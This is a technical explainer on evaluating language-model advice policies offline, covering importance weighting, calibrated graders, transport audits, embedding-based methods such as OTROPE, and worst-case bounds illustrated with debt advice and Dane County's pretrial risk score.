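To get the target policy's probability for a logged answer, the analyst feeds the answer into the target model and reads off the probability of each token, without letting the model generate any text. This is called teacher forcing. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, and the importance weight is that product divided by the corresponding product under the logging policy. Software adds logarithms instead of multiplying because the products are so small. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer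 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

Positivity still holds formally, since sampling at this temperature gives every token some chance. However, many deployed systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, so any answer containing a discarded token has a propensity of exactly zero.

Small differences between the policies multiply over the length of an answer, as disagreements with doctors did over a hospital stay. A 200-token answer has a weight of about 17,000 if the target policy makes each token 5% more probable, and about 0.00004 if it makes each token 5% less probable.

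The clone shows how much error the calculation itself adds. Its probabilities come from the same model with the same instruction, so every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100% of the log, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect mismatched tokenisation, rounding, and variation in the hosting service, which can return different probabilities for the same text.

Small errors can reduce the effective sample size this much. If errors in the log weight were normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 1.2 would reduce it to 26% of the actual sample size. For a 300-token answer with independent errors, that standard deviation corresponds to an error of about 7% per token.

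An operator can avoid some of this by recording each token's probability when the advisor writes it. This gives the weight's denominator, but the numerator still requires teacher forcing with the target model. Landesberg and Narayan found only one hosting company that did teacher forcing reliably for open-weight models, and report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't offer it for their chat models.

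For the other three targets, the raw effective sample size was 0.4% to 0.7% of the 4,961 answers, or about 20 to 35.

### Stabilised weights and their misleading sample size

Landesberg and Narayan expected stabilising the weights to solve this. Their method replaces each answer's weight with a smoother one that depends only on the grader's score. It fits one curve that rises with the score and another that falls, then mixes both with a constant weight of 1 to make the estimate as stable as possible.

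This made the effective sample size much larger. The paper gives it as over 80% in some places and over 90% in others. All four targets exceeded 80%, but only the clone (99.0%) and the policy with the changed instruction (95.4%) exceeded 90%. The unhelpful policy reached 84.6% and the larger model 82.1%.

The rankings hardly improved. The table gives the share of policy pairs that each method put in the right order, and how often it identified the best policy. Guessing would score 50% on the first measure and 20% on the second.

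| Method | Uses fresh answers | Pairs in the right order | Best policy identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weights | No | 38% | 9% |
| Stabilised weights | No | 47% | 19% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Yes | 78% | 46% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, length included | Yes | 94% | 88% |
| Raw grader scores | Yes | 91% | 80% |
| Calibrated grader scores | Yes | 92% | 84% |
| Calibrated grader scores, length included | Yes | 94% | 90% |

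The high effective sample sizes are less impressive than they look, because the method's default settings cap the variance of the weights at 1, which guarantees an effective sample size of at least 50% for any log and any target. Giving every answer a weight of 1 would guarantee 100%, but the estimate would then be the logging policy's average, regardless of the target policy.

The stabilised weights come close to doing this. When the weights average 1, the estimate equals the logging policy's average plus the covariance between weights and scores, so

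$$|\hat V-\bar r|\le s_r\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_e}-1}$$

where r̄ and s_r are the mean and standard deviation of the logged scores. An effective sample size of 95.4% means the estimate can differ from the logging policy's average by at most 0.22 standard deviations. For the unhelpful policy, the limit is 0.43. The method could not have reported that misleading users was much worse than helping them, even if the grader had given every misleading answer a zero.

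This also explains how the stabilised estimates could have small errors and still rank the policies no better than chance. Stabilising the weights cut the typical error by 84%, from 0.160 to 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale, when the unhelpful policy is excluded. The other target policies were about as good as the logging policy, so an estimator that returned something close to the logging policy's average would have small errors but couldn't be used to tell which policy was better.

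By contrast, the raw weights gave intervals that were too wide. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 98% of the time, but the average standard error was 0.18, so a typical interval covered about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The coverage-limited bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error of a weighted estimate. Let T be a set of contexts and answers typical of the target policy. T contains a share α of the target policy's answers and a share β of the logged answers.

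Answers in T make up a share β of the log and must make up a share α after reweighting, so their average weight is α/β. Their average squared weight is therefore at least (α/β)², and they contribute at least β(α/β)² = α²/β to the average squared weight of the whole log.

Outcomes vary even among people who are in the same context and receive the same answer. If σ is the smallest standard deviation of this kind anywhere in T, weighting multiplies a variance of at least σ² by the squared weight, and the variance of a single term is at least σ²α²/β. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

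$$\mathrm{SE}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

The last factor accounts for the variation in the weights within T, which the argument left out by using their average. The term χ² is the variance of those weights divided by the square of their average, so the factor is 1 when the weights are all equal.

To apply the bound to the debt-advice example, let T be all the conversations with answer B. Every conversation under the policy "always say B" is in T, so α is 1, while β is 0.001 and n is 100,000. With an 80% success rate, σ is 0.4. The bound is 0.4/√100 = 0.04, which equals the self-normalised estimator's standard error in this example.

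The coverage penalty is α/√β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.19, it is about 2.1, and the log needs more than four times as many records as it would with a penalty of 1. If β falls to 0.001, the penalty is about 28, and the log needs about 800 times as many.

To measure β for free text, Landesberg and Narayan define T by surprisal, the average negative log probability per token under the target policy. T contains every answer whose surprisal is no higher than the 90th percentile for the target policy's own answers, so α is always 0.9. The share of logged answers in T is the *target-typicality coverage*. They advise against relying on logs when this coverage is below 0.7.

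| Target policy | Raw effective sample size | Target-typicality coverage | Coverage penalty | Factor from unequal weights | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Changed instruction | 0.6% | 49.4% | 1.3 | 47 | 60.5 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 25.6% | 1.8 | 21 | 37.6 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 19.0% | 2.1 | 12 | 23.8 |

Only the clone passes, but we don't need a log to find out how well a copy of the current advisor would do. Even the clone's coverage differs from the 90% we would expect, given that its answers come from the same distribution as the logged ones.

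Poor coverage accounts for little of the large totals, although Landesberg and Narayan give it as the cause. Dividing each total by its coverage penalty leaves the factor from unequal weights. For every target except the clone, this factor is far larger than the coverage penalty. The policy with the changed instruction has the best coverage of the three and the worst total. Surprisal is an average per token, but the weight depends on the sum over all tokens, so two long answers can both count as typical while their weights differ by a factor of thousands.

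The 0.7 threshold thus tests the smaller part of the problem. A low value is a good reason to distrust the log, but even when the value is high, the analyst should still run the checks on individual weights that were needed in the hospital cases before trusting the log.

The bound doesn't explain the Arena results well either. It depends on σ, the variation in outcomes when the context and answer stay the same. Missed payments vary in this way, but the weighted estimates in this experiment used scores from a grader set to temperature zero, which gives nearly the same score for the same text. σ is therefore close to zero, and so is the bound. The raw estimates were noisy because uneven weights multiplied the differences in quality between answers, a source of variance that the derivation drops. The bound also assumes true importance weights. Stabilised weights can reduce variance by introducing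 bias, and here the bias pulled every policy's estimate towards the logging policy's.

Errors in the propensities also contributed, and Landesberg and Narayan say they can't separate their effect from that of the lack of coverage. But they also ran a simulation with exact propensities, using a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and answers of 25 to 400 tokens. For moderate and large differences between the policies, coverage fell from above 0.8 for the shortest answers to below 0.01 for the longest. The error of importance weighting grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error from scoring fresh answers stayed near 0.01 at every length.

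The simulation shows that accurate propensities wouldn't be enough for long answers. A partial remedy is to compute the weight from only the parts of an answer that affect the outcome. In the simulation, only the first token did, so a weight computed from that token alone would have avoided the problem with length. The full weight also depended on hundreds of tokens that had no effect on the outcome. In real advice, too, many wordings recommend the same thing, but an analyst has to know which differences matter before ignoring the rest.

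### Scoring fresh answers with a calibrated grader

The method that ranked 94% of pairs correctly needs no propensities. It has the target policy answer every prompt, scores the new answers with the cheap grader, converts the scores to GPT-5's scale, and averages them. This is possible because a language model can be rerun on old prompts, whereas a hospital can't try a new treatment policy on past patients.

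Fresh answers accounted for most of the improvement. The grader's raw scores on these answers ranked 91% of pairs correctly. The doubly robust estimator combined the same answers with the logs, but adding the logs did not improve the ranking. With raw weights, it reduced the share of correctly ranked pairs to 78%.

The conversion step is called calibration. The analyst takes a sample of logged answers that have both a grader score and a GPT-5 score, then fits the curve that best predicts the GPT-5 score from the grader score without ever sloping down. If answers that the grader scores at 90 get an average of 80 from GPT-5, the curve maps 90 to 80. A second version also uses answer length, because automated graders often favour long answers regardless of quality.

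Calibration matters more for estimating a policy's value than for ranking. The raw scores had a typical error of 0.083 but a standard error of only about 0.004, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true value. Calibration reduced the error to between 0.02 and 0.03. To get accurate intervals, the analyst also has to refit the curve on many resamples of the data, because a curve fitted to a few dozen labels is itself uncertain. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, this uncertainty made up about 90% of the variance. Intervals that included it contained the true value about 95% of the time.

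The savings can be large. With GPT-5 scores for 5% of the logged answers to 5,000 prompts, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score every policy's answers. The 94% figure is the average over all sample sizes and label shares. If precision is the goal, 5% is probably too few labels. Landesberg and Narayan derive a rule in which the best ratio of labels to scores is

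$$\frac{m}{n}=\sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{cal}}^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{eval}}^2}}$$

where c_S and c_Y are the costs of a grader score and a label. The two variances describe how much uncertainty comes from the curve and how much from the choice of prompts. For this experiment, the rule gives about 17%.

A calibration curve's estimates also depend on the mix of outcomes in the data used to fit it. In a separate experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used 9,999 pairs of Arena answers, in which the first answer had won about half the time. The estimates were 0.14 too low when they fitted the curve to a sample in which the first answer had won 30% of the time, and 0.14 too high when it had won 70%. An older correction, which uses the grader's separate error rates for wins and losses, stayed within 0.01 of the truth on average, but it was much less precise than the curve when the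 sample had the same mix as the full data.

### The transport audit

The curve comes from the logging policy's answers, and there is no guarantee that it fits another policy's. This is the same difficulty as trusting a grader on answer B because it was accurate on answer A. Landesberg and Narayan propose to test it directly. Let f(s, x) be the calibrated score and y the label. For any target policy π,

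$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[y]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s,x)]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[y-f(s,x)]$$

The error in the policy's estimated value equals the average difference between labels and calibrated scores on that policy's own answers. The analyst therefore collects labels for 50 to 200 of those answers and tests whether the average difference is zero. This test is called the transport audit because it checks whether the calibration carries over from one policy to another.

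The clone, the larger model and the changed instruction all passed. The unhelpful policy failed, with an average difference of −0.31, nearly a third of the scale. The curve had been fitted to answers from a helpful assistant, and it scored misleading answers higher than GPT-5 did. This inflated the unhelpful policy's estimated value, but the policy still ranked last. When a policy fails, Landesberg and Narayan advise fitting a new curve with labels from that policy or not reporting a value for it.

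They repeated the audit on 257 programming problems, where the labels came from running each program against tests. The grader, GPT-4o mini, overrated deliberately faulty programs by 0.28 and its own programs by 0.065. The second result is more worrying for an operator, because a bias of that size could reverse the order of two good policies without making either look suspicious.

Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the differences between labels and calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 200 labels, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.04 but would usually miss an error of 0.02. Landesberg and Narayan treat 0.02 as a difference worth detecting between policies, and detecting an error that small with the same reliability would take about 800 labels. Errors can also cancel in the average. If the grader overrates savings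 advice for users with high interest rates and underrates it for everyone else, the average error may be close to zero even though the scores are wrong for both groups. Separate audits for each group would reveal this, but each needs its own labels.

### Labels that don't require giving the advice

In the Arena experiment, a ranking was correct if it agreed with GPT-5's. The grader and GPT-5 came from the same company and had identical instructions, so any bias they shared, such as favouring confident answers, would have counted as accuracy. The main results used no human judgements. Landesberg and Narayan expect operators to use human raters or business measures instead, but their method doesn't cover how to choose a suitable standard. The 94% is good evidence that a cheap grader can stand in for an expensive one, but it doesn't show what happens to people who take the advice.

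The programming experiment had a better standard because each program either passes its tests or fails them. But the tests, like GPT-5, can score an answer that no user has received. Financial experts could do the same for debt advice by checking whether a new savings answer gets the arithmetic right and mentions the interest rate. For qualities like these, scoring new answers is better than reweighting logs.

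Whether a user misses a payment during the next six months is a different kind of label. In an afternoon, the operator can generate 100,000 answers that recommend savings, but none of them has an outcome until a user receives it. The operator could fit the curve to the logged outcomes and apply it to new B answers, but that would be the direct method again, since nearly all the logged outcomes followed answer A.

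The audit would catch a serious error in the resulting estimate, but it needs outcomes from users who heard B. If the operator gave B to 200 new users and 80% of them missed no payments, the standard error would be about three percentage points, and the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point error.

By then, the grader would be almost unnecessary, because the same 200 outcomes estimate B's success rate directly, with the same standard error of three points. The grader's scores can reduce that error only to the extent that they predict which of those users will miss a payment. If they explained 20% of the variance in outcomes, the standard error would fall by about a tenth.

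## Grouping differently worded answers that give the same advice

The debt-advice calculations treated each recommendation as a single answer with its own propensity. But a language model can word the same recommendation in thousands of ways, so an exact text may never recur. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 equally likely ways to tell a user to pay off the card first (answer A). Each text has a propensity of about 0.001, the same as the total for all its savings advice (answer B). An analyst who counted distinct texts would think the log was varied, though 99.9% of users received the same advice.

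An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and miss overlap that exists. If a new model recommends paying off the card but uses words the old assistant never used, comparing texts will show no overlap, even though nearly every logged user received that advice. If the wording makes no difference, the analyst can already estimate precisely from the log that about 78% of the new model's users would miss no payment.

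### The propensity of an advice class

An advice class is a set of differently worded answers that recommend the same thing. Its propensity is the sum of the propensities of its wordings:

$$\pi_0(c\mid x)=\sum_{a\in c}\pi_0(a\mid x)$$

The importance weight becomes π(c | x)/π₀(c | x), and positivity requires only that the old assistant sometimes gives every class of advice the target policy gives. In the example, class A has a propensity of 0.999 and class B has a propensity of 0.001, regardless of how many wordings each contains.

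Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, study a more general version, in which each action has a set of features, such as a film's genre. In their small example, the logging policy never takes one of the actions, which the target policy takes 20% of the time. That action has no valid weight, and the largest weight among the others is 4. Computing weights from features that the actions share makes every weight valid and reduces the largest to 1.5. They prove that such weights never increase the variance.

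Savings advice remains rare after grouping. Each B record still has a weight of 1,000, and the effective sample size for "always say B" is still 100. Weighting by exact text would usually make the effective sample size smaller, because some of the hundred B answers would be more likely than others under the target policy.

Grouping is valid if the wording affects the outcome only through the class, a condition that Saito and Joachims call "no direct effect". Otherwise, the estimate is wrong on average by

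$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_c\pi(c\mid x)\left[\bar q_0(x,c)-\bar q_\pi(x,c)\right]$$

where q̄₀ is the average outcome when the old assistant words the advice and q̄_π is the average when the target policy does.

Suppose the assistant words 90% of its card answers plainly and hedges the other 10%. Of the users who get a plain answer, 80% miss no payments, compared with 60% of those who get a hedged one. The average is 78%. A new model that always recommends the card with a hedge would have a true value of 60%, but its class weight is about 1, so the estimate is 78%. A larger log wouldn't reduce this 18-point error.

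Splitting the class would fix it. About 10,000 users received a hedged card answer, enough to estimate that success rate to within half a percentage point. But every split lowers the propensities, and if the analyst also splits by length, tone and level of detail, each text eventually becomes its own class again. Saito and Joachims suggest deliberately leaving out some less relevant features, accepting a small bias for a larger reduction in variance. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) call the no-direct-effect condition unrealistic in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, and add an outcome model so that their estimator needs weaker assumptions. But if the new model uses a tone that the old assistant never used, the analyst cannot estimate the effect of that tone from the log, even with a finer split or an outcome model.

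### Estimating class propensities by resampling

An operator can't list every wording of a piece of advice, but can estimate the total probability of all the wordings in a class by running the old assistant many times on the same logged context and counting how often that class appears. This works even when the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, and it avoids the numerical errors that Landesberg and Narayan found in their clone's weights.

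The rerun has to reproduce the whole deployed system, including the model weights, system prompt, sampling settings, conversation history, retrieved documents, and any filter that checked answers before users saw them. If the provider has since updated the model, the samples come from a different policy than the one that produced the logs, so it is safer to draw them while the old version is still running.

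If class B never appears in 1,000 samples, the 95% upper bound on its propensity is the value of p that solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is about 0.3%. Savings advice could be rare or blocked completely, but any B record would need a weight of at least about 330 under "always say B".

The bound applies to only one context. One sample from each of a thousand users would bound only the average propensity, so a group that made up 1% of users could still receive savings advice 30% of the time.

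Measuring a small propensity takes far more samples than bounding it. For a standard error of a tenth of the propensity, the operator needs about a hundred B answers, or 100,000 samples per context when the propensity is 0.001. The operator could draw that many for a few typical contexts, but not for every user in the log. No user receives these samples, so the operator can use them to estimate how rare savings advice is, but not how it affects users.

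### Errors in assigning classes

A person, or more likely another model, has to assign each answer to a class. When one class is very rare, a classifier that seems accurate can ruin the estimate. For example, a classifier might label every savings answer correctly but mislabel 1% of card answers as savings advice. In the log of 100,000 conversations, it would label 1,099 answers as B, of which 999 are really A. The estimated success rate for B would then be about 78.2%, almost the same as for A, however well savings advice really works.

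The usual checks wouldn't catch this. If the operator uses the same classifier on the resampled answers, the estimated propensity of B is 0.011, so the average weight is close to 1, as it should be. The effective sample size appears to be 1,099 instead of 100, and the standard error about one point instead of the four that the 100 real B answers would give.

For 90% of the records labelled B to be correct, the classifier could mislabel only about one card answer in 9,000 as B. A person could instead read all 1,099 flagged answers. Missing some real B answers does less damage than mislabelling card answers as B, unless the missed ones are unusual, such as the most hesitant.

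Some answers, such as "Put most of it towards the card but keep a month's rent in savings", fit neither class A nor class B. A new model might give this advice much more often than the old one. It needs its own class, with its own propensity.

### How OTROPE replaces classes with distances

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) measures how similar the answers are instead of defining classes. It uses an embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. The method needs human-labeled answers from the old model, unlabeled answers from the new model, and a grader that scores both sets.

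The algorithm embeds each prompt together with its answer. It then chooses weights for the labelled answers so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new answers. It measures closeness by optimal transport, the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another:

$$\min_{w,\Gamma}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Gamma_{ij}\,d(i,j),\qquad \sum_i\Gamma_{ij}=\frac{1}{N},\qquad \sum_j\Gamma_{ij}=w_i$$

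Here, d(i, j) is the distance between labelled answer i and new answer j, and Γ is the amount of weight moved between them. The final estimate is the grader's average score on the new answers plus a weighted average of its errors on the labelled ones:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\left(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\right)$$

This is like the doubly robust estimator, but with weights based on distance instead of propensities. *Reweighting samples under covariate shift using a Wasserstein distance criterion* (Reygner and Touboul, 2020) proves that the best weights assign each new answer's share, 1/N, to its nearest labelled answer. A labelled answer that is nearest to 30 of 2,000 new answers therefore gets a weight of 0.015. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term, which spreads the weight more widely.

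They prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow if the labelled answers cover the whole region of the embedding space that the new answers occupy and the grader's error changes gradually across that space. The estimate also approaches the true value if the grader becomes accurate everywhere, because the weights then hardly matter. Positivity therefore remains a condition, but it applies to embeddings instead of texts.

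### The simulated test

In Xiang and colleagues' toy experiment, each simulated answer is a list of five numbers, and the outcome depends on the prompt and on one combination of the five. The new policy shifts that combination by between 1 and 5, while its standard deviation among answers to the same prompt is only 0.5. The grader does not use the answer. The researchers used 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled answers and repeated the experiment 200 times. The table gives the average absolute errors.

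| Shift | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 2.03 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 6.91 | 6.42 | 4.01 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 8.68 | 8.23 | 5.99 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 9.87 | 9.88 | 7.89 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 11.45 | 11.45 | 9.46 | 6.21 |

The unweighted correction adds the grader's average error on the old answers. Because this grader ignores the answers, the corrected estimate is effectively the old policy's value, and the error in that column is roughly the true difference between the policies. OTROPE missed about 12% of the difference at a shift of 1, 48% at a shift of 3 and 66% at a shift of 5. It did better than the alternatives throughout, but it increasingly used the outcomes of the most extreme old answers in place of those of new answers well beyond them.

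In a related run with a shift of 3, increasing the number of labelled answers from 200 to 1,000 reduced the error only from 3.6 to 2.7.

The method also had an advantage that no operator would have, because its embedding contained just two numbers, the prompt and the exact combination that determined the outcome. With real advice, nobody knows in advance which features of an answer affect whether a user will miss a payment.

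### The real-data tests

For the real tests, Xiang and colleagues used human preferences between pairs of answers. They measured a policy's value as the share of comparisons it won against a pool of other models. On Chatbot Arena data, the labelled answers came from Koala-13B, an early open model, and the targets were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for graders, the labelled answers came from three Llama and Qwen models, and the targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a mixture of Claude's answers and human ones. The grader was a learned combination of five small language models.

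The last column in the table is a coverage check. It is the average distance from a new answer to the nearest labelled answer, divided by the average distance from a new answer to the nearest other new answer.

| Target | True win rate | Unweighted error | Doubly robust error | OTROPE error | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.607 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.010 | 0.98 |
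| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.103 | 5.85 |
| Claude and humans | 0.870 | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.071 | 5.71 |

OTROPE had the smallest error for every target. It also beat DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model used alone as a grader, which had errors from 0.15 to 0.23. The doubly robust baseline was at a disadvantage because the models' token probabilities weren't available, so it had to use estimated propensities.

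The Claude result is less convincing than its average suggests. Across ten repetitions, the standard deviation of OTROPE's error was 0.077, while its advantage over the doubly robust estimator was only 0.022. Each repetition drew 1,400 labelled answers from a pool of 1,408. If the draws were without replacement, the repetitions used nearly identical data, and the estimate was very sensitive to small changes in that data.

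The results also depended on the embedding, which Xiang and colleagues normally compressed to 128 numbers. When they used 64, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.076, which was barely better than the unweighted correction. A much cruder representation based on word counts gave an error of 0.006. They could compare these choices because they knew the true win rates, but an operator evaluating untried advice would have no true values to check the estimates against.

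### What transport does without overlap

Transport gives an estimate even when the two sets of texts have nothing in common, because every new answer has a nearest labelled answer. The self-normalised estimator at least fails visibly when answer B is missing.

In the debt example, suppose every labelled answer recommends the card and every new one recommends savings. The labelled answer nearest to a new answer will probably be card advice for a user with a similar question and balance. If the grader scores card advice accurately but overrates savings advice by 20 points, its average error on the labelled answers is zero. OTROPE then adds no correction and overestimates the new policy by 20 points.

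The coverage ratio might not show this. Each embedding includes the prompt, so two answers to different questions can be far apart even when they give the same advice. Suppose changing the question moves an embedding by 0.8 and changing the advice moves it by 0.1. A new savings answer could then be closer to an old card answer to the same question than to any other savings answer. The ratio would be well below 1 even though the advice didn't overlap.

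A high ratio can also reflect new answers being close to one another rather than far from the labelled ones. On RewardBench 2, 94% of the new answers were more than twice as far from a labelled answer as from another new answer, which Xiang and colleagues took to indicate weaker overlap. But the average distance to the nearest labelled answer was 0.96 for Claude, not much more than the 0.86 for GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. The ratio was high mainly because the new answers were very close to one another, possibly because the same answer appeared in comparisons with several opponents.

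Reygner and Touboul suggest another warning sign, which is that the distance remaining after reweighting does not tend to zero as the samples grow. It tends to the average gap between the new answers and the region that the old ones cover, which is zero when coverage is full. Seeing this may take an impractical number of answers. Xiang and colleagues estimated that the Chatbot Arena embeddings behave as if they had about 24 dimensions. At the rate in their proof, a thousand times more labelled answers would reduce the part of the error bound that depends on the number of those answers by only a quarter.

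A simpler check is to add up the transport weight by advice class. If all the new answers recommend savings and 99% of the weight is on labelled answers that recommend the card, the correction provides almost no information about savings advice.

### When the representation itself destroys overlap

OTROPE may match answers that give different advice because the embedding makes them look alike. The opposite problem occurs when researchers try to measure the effect of one feature of a text while holding the others constant. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) uses the example of whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Polite and rude emails may also differ in topic, so the analyst needs to compare emails that are otherwise similar. But controlling for the full text fails because the text determines whether the email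 is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is either 0 or 1.

The hundred savings answers in the debt log need a similar comparison. Suppose half of them hedge, compared with 10% of card answers. Of the 50 users who heard plain savings advice, 45 missed no payment, and of the 50 who heard the hedged version, 35 missed none. The overall success rate is therefore 80%, only two points better than for card advice. If the savings answers had hedged as rarely as the card answers, the expected rate would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%, ten points better than for card advice. The success rate for a new model that always recommends savings could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how often it hedges.

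This comparison is possible because some answers of each kind are hedged and some aren't. If the analyst controls for a detailed embedding instead, no card answer will match a savings answer, because the embedding also records the advice. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between a rich embedding, which removes overlap, and a weak one, which leaves out features that affect the outcome. They also warn that when researchers steer a model to change one feature of its text, other features usually change too, so an operator who has a model rewrite card answers as savings answers can't assume that only the advice will differ.

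*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) bounds the share of texts that retain overlap. Let R be the lowest possible error rate when guessing the feature of interest from the representation. For a text whose propensity lies between α and 1 − α, even the best guess is wrong with probability at least α, so the share of such texts is at most R/α. If a classifier can identify the advice from the embedding with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of texts have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

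In the debt log, always guessing A is wrong only 0.1% of the time, so at most 1% of the texts can fall in that range whatever representation the analyst uses. Here the assistant's behaviour, not the embedding, causes the lack of overlap.

When the positivity violation comes from how the text is represented, researchers can remove what identifies the feature and keep what affects the outcome. Gui and Veitch reduce each text to two numbers, its predicted outcomes with and without the feature, and estimate propensities from those. Neubrander and colleagues delete or mask the words that define the feature, such as "loved" and "hated" in a product review. Masking would be harder for debt advice, because the calculations and reasons in an answer often reveal its recommendation even without the words "card" and "savings".

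Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, study how a candidate's military background affects voters' ratings of a biography. They reduce the language model's internal representation of each biography to a smaller one that predicts the ratings. Their method requires that the military background could be changed without changing the other relevant features. An answer can recommend savings with or without hedging, so those two features are separable. Savings advice would be much harder to separate from mentioning an emergency fund, so an analyst would do better to treat both as part of the same advice.

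All these repairs require outcomes from texts with the feature and from texts without it. The hundred B answers provide some outcomes for B, but too few to fit a precise model. If the assistant never recommended savings, Gui and Veitch's method would have no data for one of its two predictions. Removing the advice from the representation would make the new savings answers look like the old card answers, and the estimate for "always say B" would be close to 78%, the success rate of A.

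## Bounding what a fixed rule never tried in Dane County's risk score

The original debt-advice log contained a hundred savings answers, but some advisors follow a fixed formula without exception, so their logs contain no outcomes for any alternative. Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, have used such a formula to advise judges on releasing arrested people before trial.

### The score and the experiment

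The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about an arrested person, such as age, current charge and past convictions, to produce three scores, for the risks of missing a court date, committing a new offence and committing a new violent offence. The violence score is a yes-or-no flag, given to anyone with 4 or more points. A current violent charge adds 2 points, or 3 if the person is 20 or younger. A pending charge and a prior conviction add 1 point each. One or two prior violent convictions add 1 point, and three or more add 2.

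A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no money up front. With the flag, the recommendation is automatically cash bail, but the judge makes the decision. The weights and cut-offs are public for transparency.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a field experiment with one judge in Dane County. Researchers computed the risk assessment for each first hearing and randomly decided whether the judge would see it. The judge saw it in 948 of the 1,891 cases. Across all the cases, 109 people went on to commit a new violent offence.

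The experiment randomised whether the judge saw the assessment but didn't vary the formula. Comparing the two groups therefore gives the effect of showing the judge the existing assessment. We can't estimate from it what would have happened if the judge had seen an assessment without a flag for someone with 5 points, because the formula flags everyone with 5 points. This is a structural violation of positivity, so importance weighting can't solve the problem however long the experiment runs.

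### Worst-case bounds

The log still limits what the value of a new rule could be. Let π₀(x) be the existing rule's answer in context x, π(x) the new rule's answer, r the outcome, and q(a, x) the average outcome of answer a in context x. The new rule's value has two parts:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x)=\pi_0(x)\}\,r\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x)\neq\pi_0(x)\}\,q(\pi(x),x)\right]$$

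The analyst can estimate the first part from the log, but not the second, which covers the contexts where the rules differ. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the second part must lie between 0 and the share of contexts where the rules differ. When they differ in 20% of contexts, the analyst can only narrow the value to a range 0.20 wide. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after Charles Manski, whose 1990 work Tamano cites as a classical source.

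Suppose the debt assistant never recommends savings, and a new version would recommend it to 20% of users. At present, 78% of the users in that group miss no payment, and the rate is the same among everyone else. The unaffected users contribute 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.624 to the new version's value, which therefore lies between 0.624 and 0.824. Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't shrink as the log grows.

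The present assistant's value of 0.78 will always be inside the range. The lower bound assumes that everyone who gets the new advice misses a payment, the upper bound assumes that nobody does, and the group's actual success rate under the old advice must be somewhere in between. Worst-case bounds alone therefore can't show that untried advice leads to better outcomes. They can favour a change only if the old advice has a separate drawback that outweighs the worst possible outcome.

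Comparing two new policies can be easier than valuing either one. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026), a working paper on AI agents that choose among software tools, shows that the unknown outcomes cancel wherever both policies give the same untried answer. Suppose two new debt assistants both recommend savings to the same 20% of users and otherwise choose only answers that the log covers. The operator can then estimate the difference between them without knowing the value of either. If instead one recommends savings to those users and the other recommends investing, and the log contains neither answer, the range of possible differences is 0.40 wide.

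### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

To narrow the range, the analyst has to assume some connection between the outcomes in the log and the missing ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider several such assumptions. One of them, a Lipschitz condition, limits how fast the average outcome of an answer can change as the context changes:

$$|q(a,x)-q(a,x')|\le\lambda_a\,|x-x'|$$

Suppose the debt assistant recommends savings to users who pay 10% interest or less, and the card to everyone else. Of the users at 10%, 80% missed no payment. If the success rate of savings advice changes by at most one percentage point for each point of interest, the advice would work for 75% to 85% of users at 15% interest, and for 70% to 90% at 20%. If card advice works for 72% of users at both rates, savings advice must do better at 15% but might do worse at 20%.

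Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{q\in\mathcal{M}}\ V(\pi,q)$$

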